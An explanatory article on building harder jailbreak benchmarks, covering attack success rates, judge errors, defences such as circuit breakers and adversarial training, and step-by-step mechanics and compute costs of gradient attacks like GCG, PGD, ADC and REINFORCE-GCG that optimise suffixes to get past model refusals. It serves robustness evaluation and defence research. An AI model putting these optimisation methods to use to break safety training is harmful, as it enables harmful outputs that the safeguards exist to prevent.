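# Making jailbreak benchmarks harder: attack steps, adversarial token budgets and best-of-k scoring

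## What a jailbreak benchmark measures, and why attack strength decides the result

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with cybercrime, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play prompt that casts the model as a character with no rules. Others are strings of near-gibberish that a computer finds by optimisation. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often such inputs work. Developers use these benchmarks to compare models or to check whether a new safeguard helps, and attack researchers use them to show that their method beats an older one. The measured success rate depends on both the model and the strength of the attack.

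### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark starts from a set of harmful requests, which researchers often call behaviours, and a target model, with or without an added defence. An attack turns each request into a prompt meant to get past the refusal. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the target's response counts as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack obtained a response that the judge counts as harmful:

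ASR = (1/N) · Σ J(qᵢ, rᵢ)

Here N is the number of requests, qᵢ is the i-th request, rᵢ is the target's response to the attacked version of qᵢ, and J is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is one of two standard examples from 2024. It collected 510 behaviours, 400 textual and the rest involving images, and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. It reserved 410 behaviours for the final test and left 100 for development, so that nobody tunes an attack or a defence on the test behaviours. A response counts as a successful attack if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the code it writes has a bug. Without that rule, a model too weak to write working code would look safe.

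*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. The benign requests are included because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. With no defence added, Llama-2, a chat model Meta released in 2023, refused more than 60% of the benign requests, while Vicuna, another open chat model from that year, refused 9%. Chao and colleagues publish the attack prompts and keep a public leaderboard, but they do not prescribe how an attack must work, because they expect a good attacker to adapt it to the defence.

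Newer benchmarks keep the same structure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Their attacker sees only the prompt and the response, whereas a white-box attacker can also read the model's weights and compute gradients through it, which allows a far more thorough search.

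### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that some input makes the model do what it should refuse, but a failure shows only that this attack didn't work at these settings.

Suppose the rules let the attacker add any 20 tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one.) Call a request breakable if at least one allowed suffix draws a harmful response, and let V be the share of breakable requests in the test set. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The best-known white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tries about 256,000 of them per request at its usual settings. Each success proves that a request is breakable, but GCG will miss many suffixes that work, so its attack success rate (ASR) satisfies ASR ≤ V. Even if ASR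 is zero, V could have any value from 0 to 1.

The inequality depends on an accurate judge. If the judge counts harmless responses as harmful, the measured rate can exceed V and so would not be a lower bound on it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a comparison of defences. It uses two defended models, 200 requests, and one attack run first briefly and then at length.

| | Weak attack | Stronger attack |
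|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 4 of 200 (2%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Defence B | 4 of 200 (2%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |

Think of each request as having a breaking point, the amount of search at which the attack first succeeds. The ASR at a given strength is then the share of requests whose breaking points lie below that strength. Both defences have four requests that give way almost at once. Under B most of the others lie just beyond the weak attack's reach, while under A they lie far beyond it. A larger test set would not help: with 2,000 requests the weak attack would still return about 2% for both defences, only with narrower error bars. (An attack strong enough to break every request would hide the difference too, from the other end.)

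On Llama-2, Chao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0% for PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, 0% for a popular hand-written template, and 3% for GCG. These three results alone would have made Llama-2 look nearly immune, but a fourth attack reached 90%. It combines a carefully built prompt template with a random search over suffixes, and it needed an average of 25 queries per request, not counting the work of preparing the template and the starting suffix.

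Testing with a weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. Chao and colleagues protected Vicuna with three simple defences and replayed prompts that had worked on the unprotected model. GCG's prompts succeeded 3% of the time against a perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks statistically improbable. They succeeded 4% of the time against SmoothLLM, which queries the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt, and 17% against Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what is left. The template-and-search attack's prompts succeeded 88%, 68% and 24% of the time against the same three defences, so Erase-and-Check went from worst to best. Chao and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because none of the replayed prompts was designed with the defence in mind. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge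 of the defence, might succeed more often.

In the MLCommons results, three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacked prompts than to the plain ones. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the lower rate under attack cannot be a measure of how vulnerable these models are. Maple and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to follow the rewritten prompt, the judge may have failed to decode the response, or the model may have recognised the jailbreak, but their data cannot distinguish between these causes. Whatever the cause, the attacks in the set were not the best available against those models.

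ASRs from different sources are therefore seldom comparable. GCG scored 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in HarmBench and 3% on the same model in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's generally lower GCG figures mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as a statistical estimate, like a survival rate in a clinical trial. The quantity it estimates depends on which requests the test draws on, what the attacker may do, what counts as success, and how the results of several attempts are combined into one. Comparing two ASRs is sound only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each measurement is valid.

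### How the judge changes the number

The oldest way to judge an attack is to count it as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This check is fast and free, but it also counts gibberish and changes of subject as successes when they contain no refusal phrase, and optimised suffixes often produce both. A semantic judge, usually a language model with written instructions, assesses whether the response fulfils the harmful request.

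Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection from 2023, and scored the results with both a refusal-phrase check and a semantic judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, the attack success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o, about a third lower. On LLaMA-3.2-1B the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%, a drop of more than two fifths. The phrase check did not work on the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, because that model rarely uses the stock refusal phrases while it reasons. Tan and colleagues therefore scored it with GPT-4o alone and got 4.0%.

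Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even wider gap when they tested eight attacks on three models. The mean ASR was 68.3% by keywords and 26.8% by a semantic judge. The attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Hmong ranked first by keywords, at 96.0%, and last by the semantic judge, at 2.7%. The researchers read Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

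Refusal matching also agrees with human labels less often than model-based judges do. Mazeika and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 69.9% of responses, while their own trained classifier agreed on 93.2%. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues found that refusal matching agreed with people on 56.0% of responses and flagged 64.2% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, the language model they chose as their judge, agreed on 90.7% and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses.

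A semantic judge is the better instrument, though high agreement with human labels on one set of responses does not carry over to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled calibration set and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the judge would have flagged at least about 38% of the benchmark's own responses, even if every one were harmless, but the benchmark reported only 18.65% as unsafe. The judge's error rates on those responses must therefore have been quite different. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit in which judges did no better than chance, on average, on the unusual responses that robustness tests produce.

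These errors matter most when the ASR is low. In the invented table, two false alarms would account for half of a 2% score, and the problem grows when each request gets many attempts. A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. In the extreme case, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a defence runs the benchmark's own judge on every response and blocks whatever it flags. This defence gets a perfect score by construction, even though it lets through any harmful responses the judge misses.

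### Four kinds of strong defence

Attack strength matters most when testing defences that already keep the success rate of weak attacks near zero, because weak attacks can't show which of these defences is more robust. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some language model defences overestimated their robustness. Four kinds of defence recur in this literature.

In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse the attacked prompts. HarmBench includes one such method, R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, repeatedly optimizes them with GCG against the current version of the model, and trains the model to refuse them.

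Circuit breakers fine-tune a model to move the internal activations that accompany harmful output away from their usual pattern, while leaving those for ordinary requests roughly unchanged. A model that starts to comply with a harmful request then tends to produce nonsense.

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so an attack that forces a compliant opening often gets the model to comply for the rest of the response. "Deep" safety alignment addresses this by training the model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which teaches it to recover partway through.

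Prompt injection is a somewhat different threat. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Developers train against it by planting such instructions in the training examples and teaching the model to ignore them and carry out the user's request.

### The usual attack settings

Most published GCG results rest on a handful of default values that go back to the attack's first appearance in 2023.

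| Setting | Usual value | What a larger value adds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (updates of the suffix) | about 500 | a longer search from the same start |
| Adversarial token budget | 20 tokens | more positions the attacker may fill freely |
| Runs per request | 1 | restarts from other starting points or random seeds |
| Responses per attacked prompt | 1, greedy | further chances for a harmful response |

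HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use greedy decoding for efficiency and reproducibility. The model always emits its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time. HarmBench generates 512 tokens per response, while JailbreakBench generates 150. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only matched strings.

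The defaults are modest because attacks take a lot of computing time. Mazeika and colleagues put GCG at 20 minutes per request for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, one run of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours on one model takes about 67 hours. Trying a second seed or a longer suffix adds to that.

Many evaluations reduce the search further. Nguyen and colleagues kept the 20-token suffix but halved the steps to 250. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps and 100 candidate suffixes per step, where JailbreakBench uses 500 steps and 512 candidates. That comes to 20,000 candidates per run, less than a tenth of the usual 256,000. They repeated every attack with ten random seeds but averaged the results, which made the estimate steadier without strengthening the attack. They take the 4.0% score on GPT-OSS-20B as a sign that larger models resist GCG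 better. They may be right, but a search this short would also score low on a large model that a longer search could break.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object to the usual practice of testing an attack at one or a few settings. They argue that success varies substantially with an attack's parameters, and that defenders need to know how typical a reported success rate is across settings and how much a single configuration misses.

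## How the gradient attacks work, step by step

Most papers give an attack's length in steps, but one step of a typical GCG run takes over a hundred times as much computation as one step of some other attacks. The attacks in this section all need white-box access to the model. They repeatedly adjust part of the input to lower a number called the loss, and they differ mainly in how they choose each adjustment.

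### The token-forcing loss

An optimiser needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Attackers therefore pick a target response, usually the opening words of a compliant answer, and measure how likely the model is to produce it. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of that target:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | C(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the adversarial suffix, C(x) is the whole prompt with the suffix in place, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. Suppose the target has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is there, a probability of 0.25. The whole target then has a probability of 0.125 and the loss is −ln 0.125, or about 2.08. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target. (Some papers divide the sum by the number of target tokens, so loss values from different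 papers may be on different scales.)

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG with a target that starts with "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. Restating the request keeps the response on topic, and they hoped that a model that had started to comply would continue. They also considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but that would tie the attack to one wording when many would do. Another option was "Sure" alone, but a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

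A suffix that makes the model produce the target text often fails to get a harmful response. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of its best attack's suffixes made Llama-2 produce the exact target, while the attack success rate was 68%. At least 19% of the suffixes therefore produced the target without getting a harmful response. A low loss is evidence that the optimiser works, but the judge still has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

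The formula does not require a harmful target. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, compared optimisers on targets of ten random tokens and used the single word "Hacked" as the target for prompt injection. Benchmark builders can debug an attack on targets like these before running it on harmful requests.

### Why text is hard to optimise

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each input number, predicts the effect of such small changes well. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, since there is no token halfway between "lamp" and "river".

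A gradient still exists, because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. This lookup is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If the attacker treats those entries as continuous, a single backward pass (the computation that traces the loss back to the inputs) gives a slope for each one. For a 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 640,000 estimates, one for each possible token at each position.

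Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the estimate as a first-order Taylor approximation. If a token with embedding e is replaced by one with embedding e′, then

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L · (e′ − e)

The approximation is good when e′ is close to e, but a token swap usually puts e′ far from e, and the true loss can curve a great deal in between. GCG therefore has to test hundreds of swaps. As Li and colleagues point out, if the gradient were accurate, the attacker could take the top-ranked swap at every step without testing any others.

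### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token substitutions, then computes the exact loss for some of them. With the usual settings, one step goes as follows.

1. Run the model forward and backward once, to get the gradient for every token at every suffix position.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient. With k = 256, this gives 5,120 possible swaps.
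3. Draw a random batch from the shortlist, usually 512 candidates, each of which differs from the current suffix in exactly one token.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

This toy example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "Name a fruit", the target is "pear", and the suffix has three positions, which all start as "lamp". The vocabulary has six words: lamp, river, green, orchard, seven and slow. At the start, the model gives "pear" a probability of 2%, so the loss is 3.91. There are 15 possible single swaps. With k = 2, the shortlist contains six of them, and the attack tests a random batch of four from that shortlist.

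| Swap tested | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss | Probability of "pear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: green | −2.1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| Position 2: orchard | −1.8 | 2.30 | 10% |
| Position 2: slow | −0.9 | 3.51 | 3% |
| Position 3: river | −0.7 | 3.22 | 4% |

The swap with the best prediction actually increases the loss. GCG keeps "orchard" in position 2, and the suffix becomes "lamp orchard lamp". The next step computes a new gradient for this suffix, because the old predictions applied only to the old one. GCG never tested two of the shortlisted swaps or the nine that missed the shortlist. Any of them might have been better than "orchard", which is one reason two runs with different random seeds can end with different suffixes.

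GCG also replaces the current suffix with the best new candidate even if all the candidates are worse than the current one, so the last suffix of a run may not be the best.

Small changes to this procedure can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier attack, works in nearly the same way but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 25% for AutoPrompt and 88% for GCG when the model had to produce an exact string.

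### Better swaps: I-GCG, MAC and TAO

Dozens of later attacks keep GCG's basic loop and change one or two parts of it. Two of them are called I-GCG, so results tables can be misleading.

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave their own method that name in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. Its main change to the search is that a step can replace several tokens. The attack ranks the single swaps by their actual loss, takes the best few (seven in their experiments) and merges them one after another, so the first merged candidate contains one swap, the next two, and so on. Two swaps that help separately may not help together, so the attack tests the merged candidates and keeps the best. Testing them takes only a handful of extra forward passes. In the toy example, the attack would also try "lamp orchard river".

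Jia and colleagues also extended the target with a phrase in which the model describes its own output as harmful, and they started each run from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. Reusing a suffix complicates any comparison by steps, because the step count for the new request leaves out the work of finding that suffix.

*Claudini* lists this method as MC-GCG and uses "I-GCG" for the attack by Li and colleagues, which alters the gradient instead. Each block in a language model computes R(z) from its input z and adds the two, giving z′ = z + R(z). The gradient therefore flows back along two routes, one through the skip connection, which carries z unchanged, and one through R. Li and colleagues found that in most blocks of Llama-2 the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, and that the skip connection had much more influence on the loss. They therefore multiply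 the gradient through R by a factor, 0.5 in their experiments, and leave the forward pass unchanged.

On 100 requests to Llama-2, this change raised the share of exact target matches from 54% to 72% and the attack success rate from 38% to 62%. When Li and colleagues weakened the skip connection's gradient instead, both rates fell to zero. Their explanation is more convincing with this control, because it rules out the possibility that shrinking any part of the gradient would help. *Claudini* calls the version with the original change I-GCG-LSGM in its results. A second technique from Li and colleagues' paper, LILA, uses the model's intermediate activations to guide the search.

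MAC, short for Momentum Accelerated GCG, smooths the gradient over time. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, replace the current gradient gₜ with a running average:

g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

The shortlist then depends on recent steps as well as the current one. With μ = 0 the method is plain GCG. Zhang and Wei tested it with runs of only 20 steps and scored the responses with a refusal-phrase check. When they attacked each request separately, the best momentum setting raised the success rate on Vicuna from 75.0% to 76.6%, a gain no larger than the spread between repeated runs. When they sought one suffix for many requests at once, momentum helped more, raising the average success rate from 38.1% to 48.6%, although the spread was wide there too. This makes sense because a gradient that comes from a different request each time is noisier, so averaging improves it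 more.

TAO changes the ranking of the shortlist. GCG ranks a swap by the dot product of the negative gradient and the move from the old embedding to the new one, which can be written as

score = ‖∇L‖ · ‖e′ − e‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent. A distant token can therefore score well even if it lies in a poor direction. Take a gradient of length 1. A token at distance 5 with cos θ = 0.3 scores 1.5, while a token at distance 1.2 with cos θ = 0.9 scores 1.08. GCG prefers the first, although it is a long jump mostly sideways, and long jumps are where the Taylor approximation is least reliable. Xu and colleagues first keep the k tokens with the highest cos θ. From these they sample candidates at random, with higher odds for those with a larger score, and then test the candidates with forward passes as GCG does.

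TAO also uses a new two-stage loss. The first stage rewards the target and penalises refusals that follow it. Once the model's response begins with something close to the target, the second stage penalises the harmless continuation the model currently produces, to push the search away from it. Xu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for TAO on all three models they tested, but they report the same for Jia and colleagues' I-GCG, so those rates don't show which attack is stronger.

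You cannot always tell from a method's name which of these parts an evaluation used. For example, *Claudini* keeps TAO's way of choosing candidates but removes its two-stage loss, because it compares all attacks on the plain token-forcing loss.

### Continuous relaxations: GBDA, PGD and ADC

A continuous relaxation avoids the jumps by letting each position hold a blend of tokens during the search. Each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative, and they sum to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. If position 2 is 60% "orchard" and 40% "green", its input is 0.6 times the embedding of "orchard" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "green". The weights can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works, and a single step can adjust every position.

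At the end, the attacker must turn the blend into actual tokens, usually by keeping only the token with the largest weight at each position. This moves the input, sometimes a long way, and the loss can jump. In the toy example, a blend might reach a loss of 0.4, which means a 67% chance of "pear", while the real suffix made from it has a loss of 2.30. The three main relaxations differ most in how they limit this jump.

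GBDA predates the jailbreak literature. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to fool text classifiers. It learns a probability distribution over tokens for each position. During the search, it draws soft samples from that distribution using Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise, then applies a temperature. Lower temperatures bring each sample closer to a single token. At the end, it draws real token sequences and tries them until one works or it reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues expected some draws to fail because the optimiser had only minimised an approximation of the true loss.

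GBDA did poorly against chat models. Zou and colleagues got no matches from it in the exact-string test in which GCG scored 88%. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) note one weakness of GBDA. Low temperatures make each sample nearly a single token, but nothing forces the learned distribution to settle on one token, so different draws can give quite different suffixes.

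Their own attack, PGD, stores the weights directly and corrects them after each gradient update. Suppose an update leaves the weights for "orchard", "green" and "slow" at 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, which is not a valid blend. PGD moves to the nearest valid one by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting anything negative to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This correction tends to remove weak tokens. A second correction limits how evenly the weight is spread, measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σp². The index is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for the corrected blend. If the limit is 0.32, PGD moves the blend to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

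After both corrections, PGD picks the token with the most weight at each position, runs the resulting text through the model and keeps the best text so far. The output is a real prompt with a known loss, and a bad conversion at one step does no lasting harm. In one example on Falcon-7B-instruct, PGD narrowed the options from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. But Geisler and colleagues sometimes saw many steps go by without a better real prompt, while the blend kept changing. They credit the choice of relaxation for most of the improvement over GBDA. The evidence for the second correction is weak, because the average loss fell only from 0.085 to 0.078 with it, and the standard errors were 0.010 and 0.009.

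ADC tightens the blend as the search succeeds. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that converting a dense blend straight to tokens made the loss rise sharply. They therefore limit the average number of tokens that may share a position to

S = exp(number of target tokens the model currently gets wrong)

With eleven wrong tokens, S is about 60,000, which is larger than Llama-2's vocabulary, so it imposes no limit. With five wrong it is 148, and with one wrong it is 2.7. Since a position can't hold 2.7 tokens, ADC lets 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. When the model gets the whole target right, S is 1 and every position must hold a single token. The blend is already sparse by then, so the last conversion changes little.

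ADC uses a very large learning rate and strong momentum to escape local minima. It runs 16 random starts in parallel and stops as soon as the text version of any of them succeeds. The ADC+ variant runs eight starts and, if none works, passes the best result to GCG for 100 more steps. Hu and colleagues added the GCG stage because ADC slows down once the loss is low. ADC+ thus uses the relaxation to search broadly and GCG's exact tests to finish.

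### Embedding-space attacks

An embedding-space attack optimises the input vectors directly and does not have to end with text, so the vectors can take values that match no token or blend of tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks get past a model's safety training more efficiently than discrete attacks or fine-tuning do. This is to be expected, because the attacker has far more inputs to choose from and avoids the loss from converting vectors to tokens.

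Only someone who runs the model can feed it arbitrary vectors, because chat windows and ordinary programming interfaces accept only text. The attack is therefore realistic for open-weight models. For a model behind an interface, a success shows that the harmful behaviour is still present in the network, but not whether any text can bring it out. A benchmark should report embedding-space results separately from text-based attack success rates, because the two allow different inputs. A low loss on a blend in the middle of a relaxation run is also only an embedding-space result until the attack has converted the blend to text and tested it.

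### Replacing the fixed target with a judge

All the attacks described so far aim for a fixed opening, so they can reach their target without getting a harmful response. In one case on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for maximising the probability that a judge finds the response harmful instead.

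The obstacle is that a response consists of discrete tokens, so the judge's verdict has no direct gradient with respect to the prompt. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, gets around this by sampling responses and making the good ones more likely. At each step, REINFORCE-GCG collects up to four responses:

- the usual fixed target
- a random sample from the model
- the model's greedy response
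- the most likely harmful response it has seen so far, if there is one

The judge gives each a reward r between 0 and 1. The weight of a response is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and the new loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | C(x))

where yᵢ is the i-th response and wᵢ is its weight. With three responses and rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The attack then looks for a suffix that makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. (If all the rewards were equal, all the weights would be zero, so Geisler and colleagues adjust the formula to keep the search moving in that case.) The rest of the step follows GCG, with a gradient, a shortlist, a batch of single swaps and an exact test. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the only response is the fixed target and its reward is always 1. The same change of loss turns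 PGD into REINFORCE-PGD.

At the usual settings, the new loss raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. In these runs, most of the benefit seems to come from the exact tests that pick the winning swap, not from the gradient used to shortlist candidates. The attack still did well when Geisler and colleagues drew up the shortlist with the old gradient and used the new loss only to pick the winner. Even random swaps beat standard GCG by a wide margin when the winner was picked with the new loss.

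If the same judge guides the attack and scores the final responses, the search may find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The GCG runs used one judge for both. The PGD runs used one HarmBench judge for the search and another for scoring, and the gain was still large on Gemma 1.1 7B, from 54% to 84%, though on Llama-2 it was only from 17% to 22%. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in the responses they sampled, but a benchmark that includes this attack should still score responses with a judge that wasn't used in the search.

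### What a step costs

The compute a step uses can be estimated from the number of times it runs the model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. In a forward pass, each of the model's N parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. A full backward pass takes about twice as many, 4NL. *Claudini* uses these two figures to give every attack the same FLOP budget, counting only parameters outside the embedding table.

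For a model with N = 8 billion parameters and a sequence of L = 100 tokens, including the request, the suffix and the target, a forward pass takes 2 × 8×10⁹ × 100 = 1.6×10¹² FLOPs and a backward pass takes 3.2×10¹². A plain relaxation step uses one of each, or 4.8×10¹² FLOPs. A GCG step with 128 candidates uses the same two passes to compute its gradient, then 128 more forward passes, for a total of about 2.1×10¹⁴ FLOPs, roughly 44 times as many. With B candidates the ratio is 1 + B/3, so at the usual 512 candidates it is about 172.

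The table applies the same rule to the attacks at common settings. PGD and ADC each need one more forward pass per step than a plain relaxation, because they test the converted text.

| Attack | Cost per step | FLOPs per step | Usual steps | FLOPs per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 candidates | 1,030 NL | 8.2×10¹⁴ | 500 | 4.1×10¹⁷ |
| GCG, 128 candidates | 262 NL | 2.1×10¹⁴ | 500 | 1.0×10¹⁷ |
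| PGD | 8 NL | 6.4×10¹² | 5,000 | 3.2×10¹⁶ |
| ADC, 16 starts | 128 NL | 1.0×10¹⁴ | 5,000 | 5.1×10¹⁷ |

A budget of 500 steps therefore allows very different amounts of search depending on the attack. The computation needed for 500 GCG steps with 128 candidates would cover almost 22,000 steps of a plain relaxation. Giving every attack 500 steps would leave PGD with too little search, while giving every attack 5,000 would give GCG about 130 times PGD's computation. Measured speeds agree with the estimate in order of magnitude. On Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues (2024) ran 28.2 PGD steps per second and 0.3 GCG steps per second, a ratio of 94, compared with the formula's estimate of about 65 for their 256 candidates. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since they ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel.

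Most variants of GCG take about as much compute per step as the original, because most of that compute goes to forward passes on candidates. REINFORCE-GCG takes more because it has to generate and judge new responses at every step, and it may have to test each candidate against three responses instead of one.

Two choices about how to count compute can change these comparisons. The first is whether the backward pass includes gradients for the model's weights, which an attack never uses. The figure of 4NL includes them. Hu and colleagues count only the gradient for the input and put a backward pass at 2NL, the same as a forward pass. By their count, a full ADC run uses 93% as much compute as a full GCG run, but it uses 124% as much if a backward pass is counted as 4NL.

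The other choice is whether to count the judge's compute. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, generate and judge a response after every step and count the compute for both. Their responses averaged 180 to 320 tokens, and the judge read about 2,000 tokens each time. If the target and the judge both have 8 billion parameters, this adds about 3.6×10¹³ FLOPs per step. That is only 17% of the compute for a GCG step with 128 candidates, but 7.5 times the compute for a plain relaxation step. With it included, a GCG step takes about 6 times the compute of a relaxation step, down from 44. An evaluator can recover most of the relaxation's advantage by calling the judge only once every hundred steps or so, or only when the loss on the converted text reaches a new low.

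## Choosing the number of steps and restarts

GCG's usual 500 steps date from 2023 and suited the models of that time. Other attacks, or attacks on newer defences, may need many more, so a benchmark builder has to find the number by experiment. The builder must also decide whether to use the available computation for one long run per request or several shorter restarts.

### Finding where the curves level off

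The basic method comes from research on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to confirm that success no longer rises. Its argument for long runs is that hardly any realistic attacker could afford 100 steps but not 1,000. For a jailbreak benchmark, the procedure looks like this:

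1. Choose a pilot set of requests from outside the final test, such as HarmBench's 100 development behaviours.
2. Run the attack well past its usual length and record the token-forcing loss at every step.
3. Each time the step count doubles, generate a response with the current suffix and judge it.
4. Plot the mean loss and the attack success rate (ASR) against steps, with steps on a logarithmic scale.
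5. Keep doubling until both curves are flat.

Here is an invented pilot with 50 requests.

| Steps | Mean loss | Requests broken so far |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.42 | 11 |
| 500 | 1.10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 27 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 27 |

This attack scores 34% at 500 steps and 54% at 2,000. Doubling to 4,000 steps broke none of the 23 remaining requests, so 2,000 is a reasonable choice. But the pilot is small, and this result is compatible with the extra steps breaking up to about 12% of such requests.

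*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the number of steps needed differs substantially between attacks and between defences, so a benchmark that compares several defences should run the pilot on each and use the largest count that any of them needs. For a relaxed version of GCG, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found that 2,000 steps gave more consistent results than 500. The relaxed version's 500-step runs were up to 43 times as fast as GCG's. At that speed, 2,000 steps would take about a tenth as long as 500 GCG steps.

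A fixed count also treats all requests as equally hard. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) criticises this and extends the search only when earlier attempts have failed. Suppose the attack succeeds on 120 of 200 requests within 500 steps and continues to 2,000 steps on the other 80. The total is at most 220,000 steps, compared with 400,000 if every request gets the full 2,000. The comparison between defences stays fair as long as they all have the same upper limit.

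### Why the loss and the success rate can part

The loss can fall while the ASR stays the same, because a likelier target opening doesn't guarantee a harmful response. This can also happen when the loss is averaged over requests. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that a request's loss usually stays above zero after the attack has succeeded on that request. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the mean loss by reducing the loss on easy requests, while making no progress on the hard ones.

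The ASR can also jump while the loss barely changes. Suppose the first target token has a probability of 49% and the first token of a refusal has 51%. Greedy decoding picks the refusal token. If the two probabilities swap, the loss falls by only 0.04, but the response now starts with the first target token.

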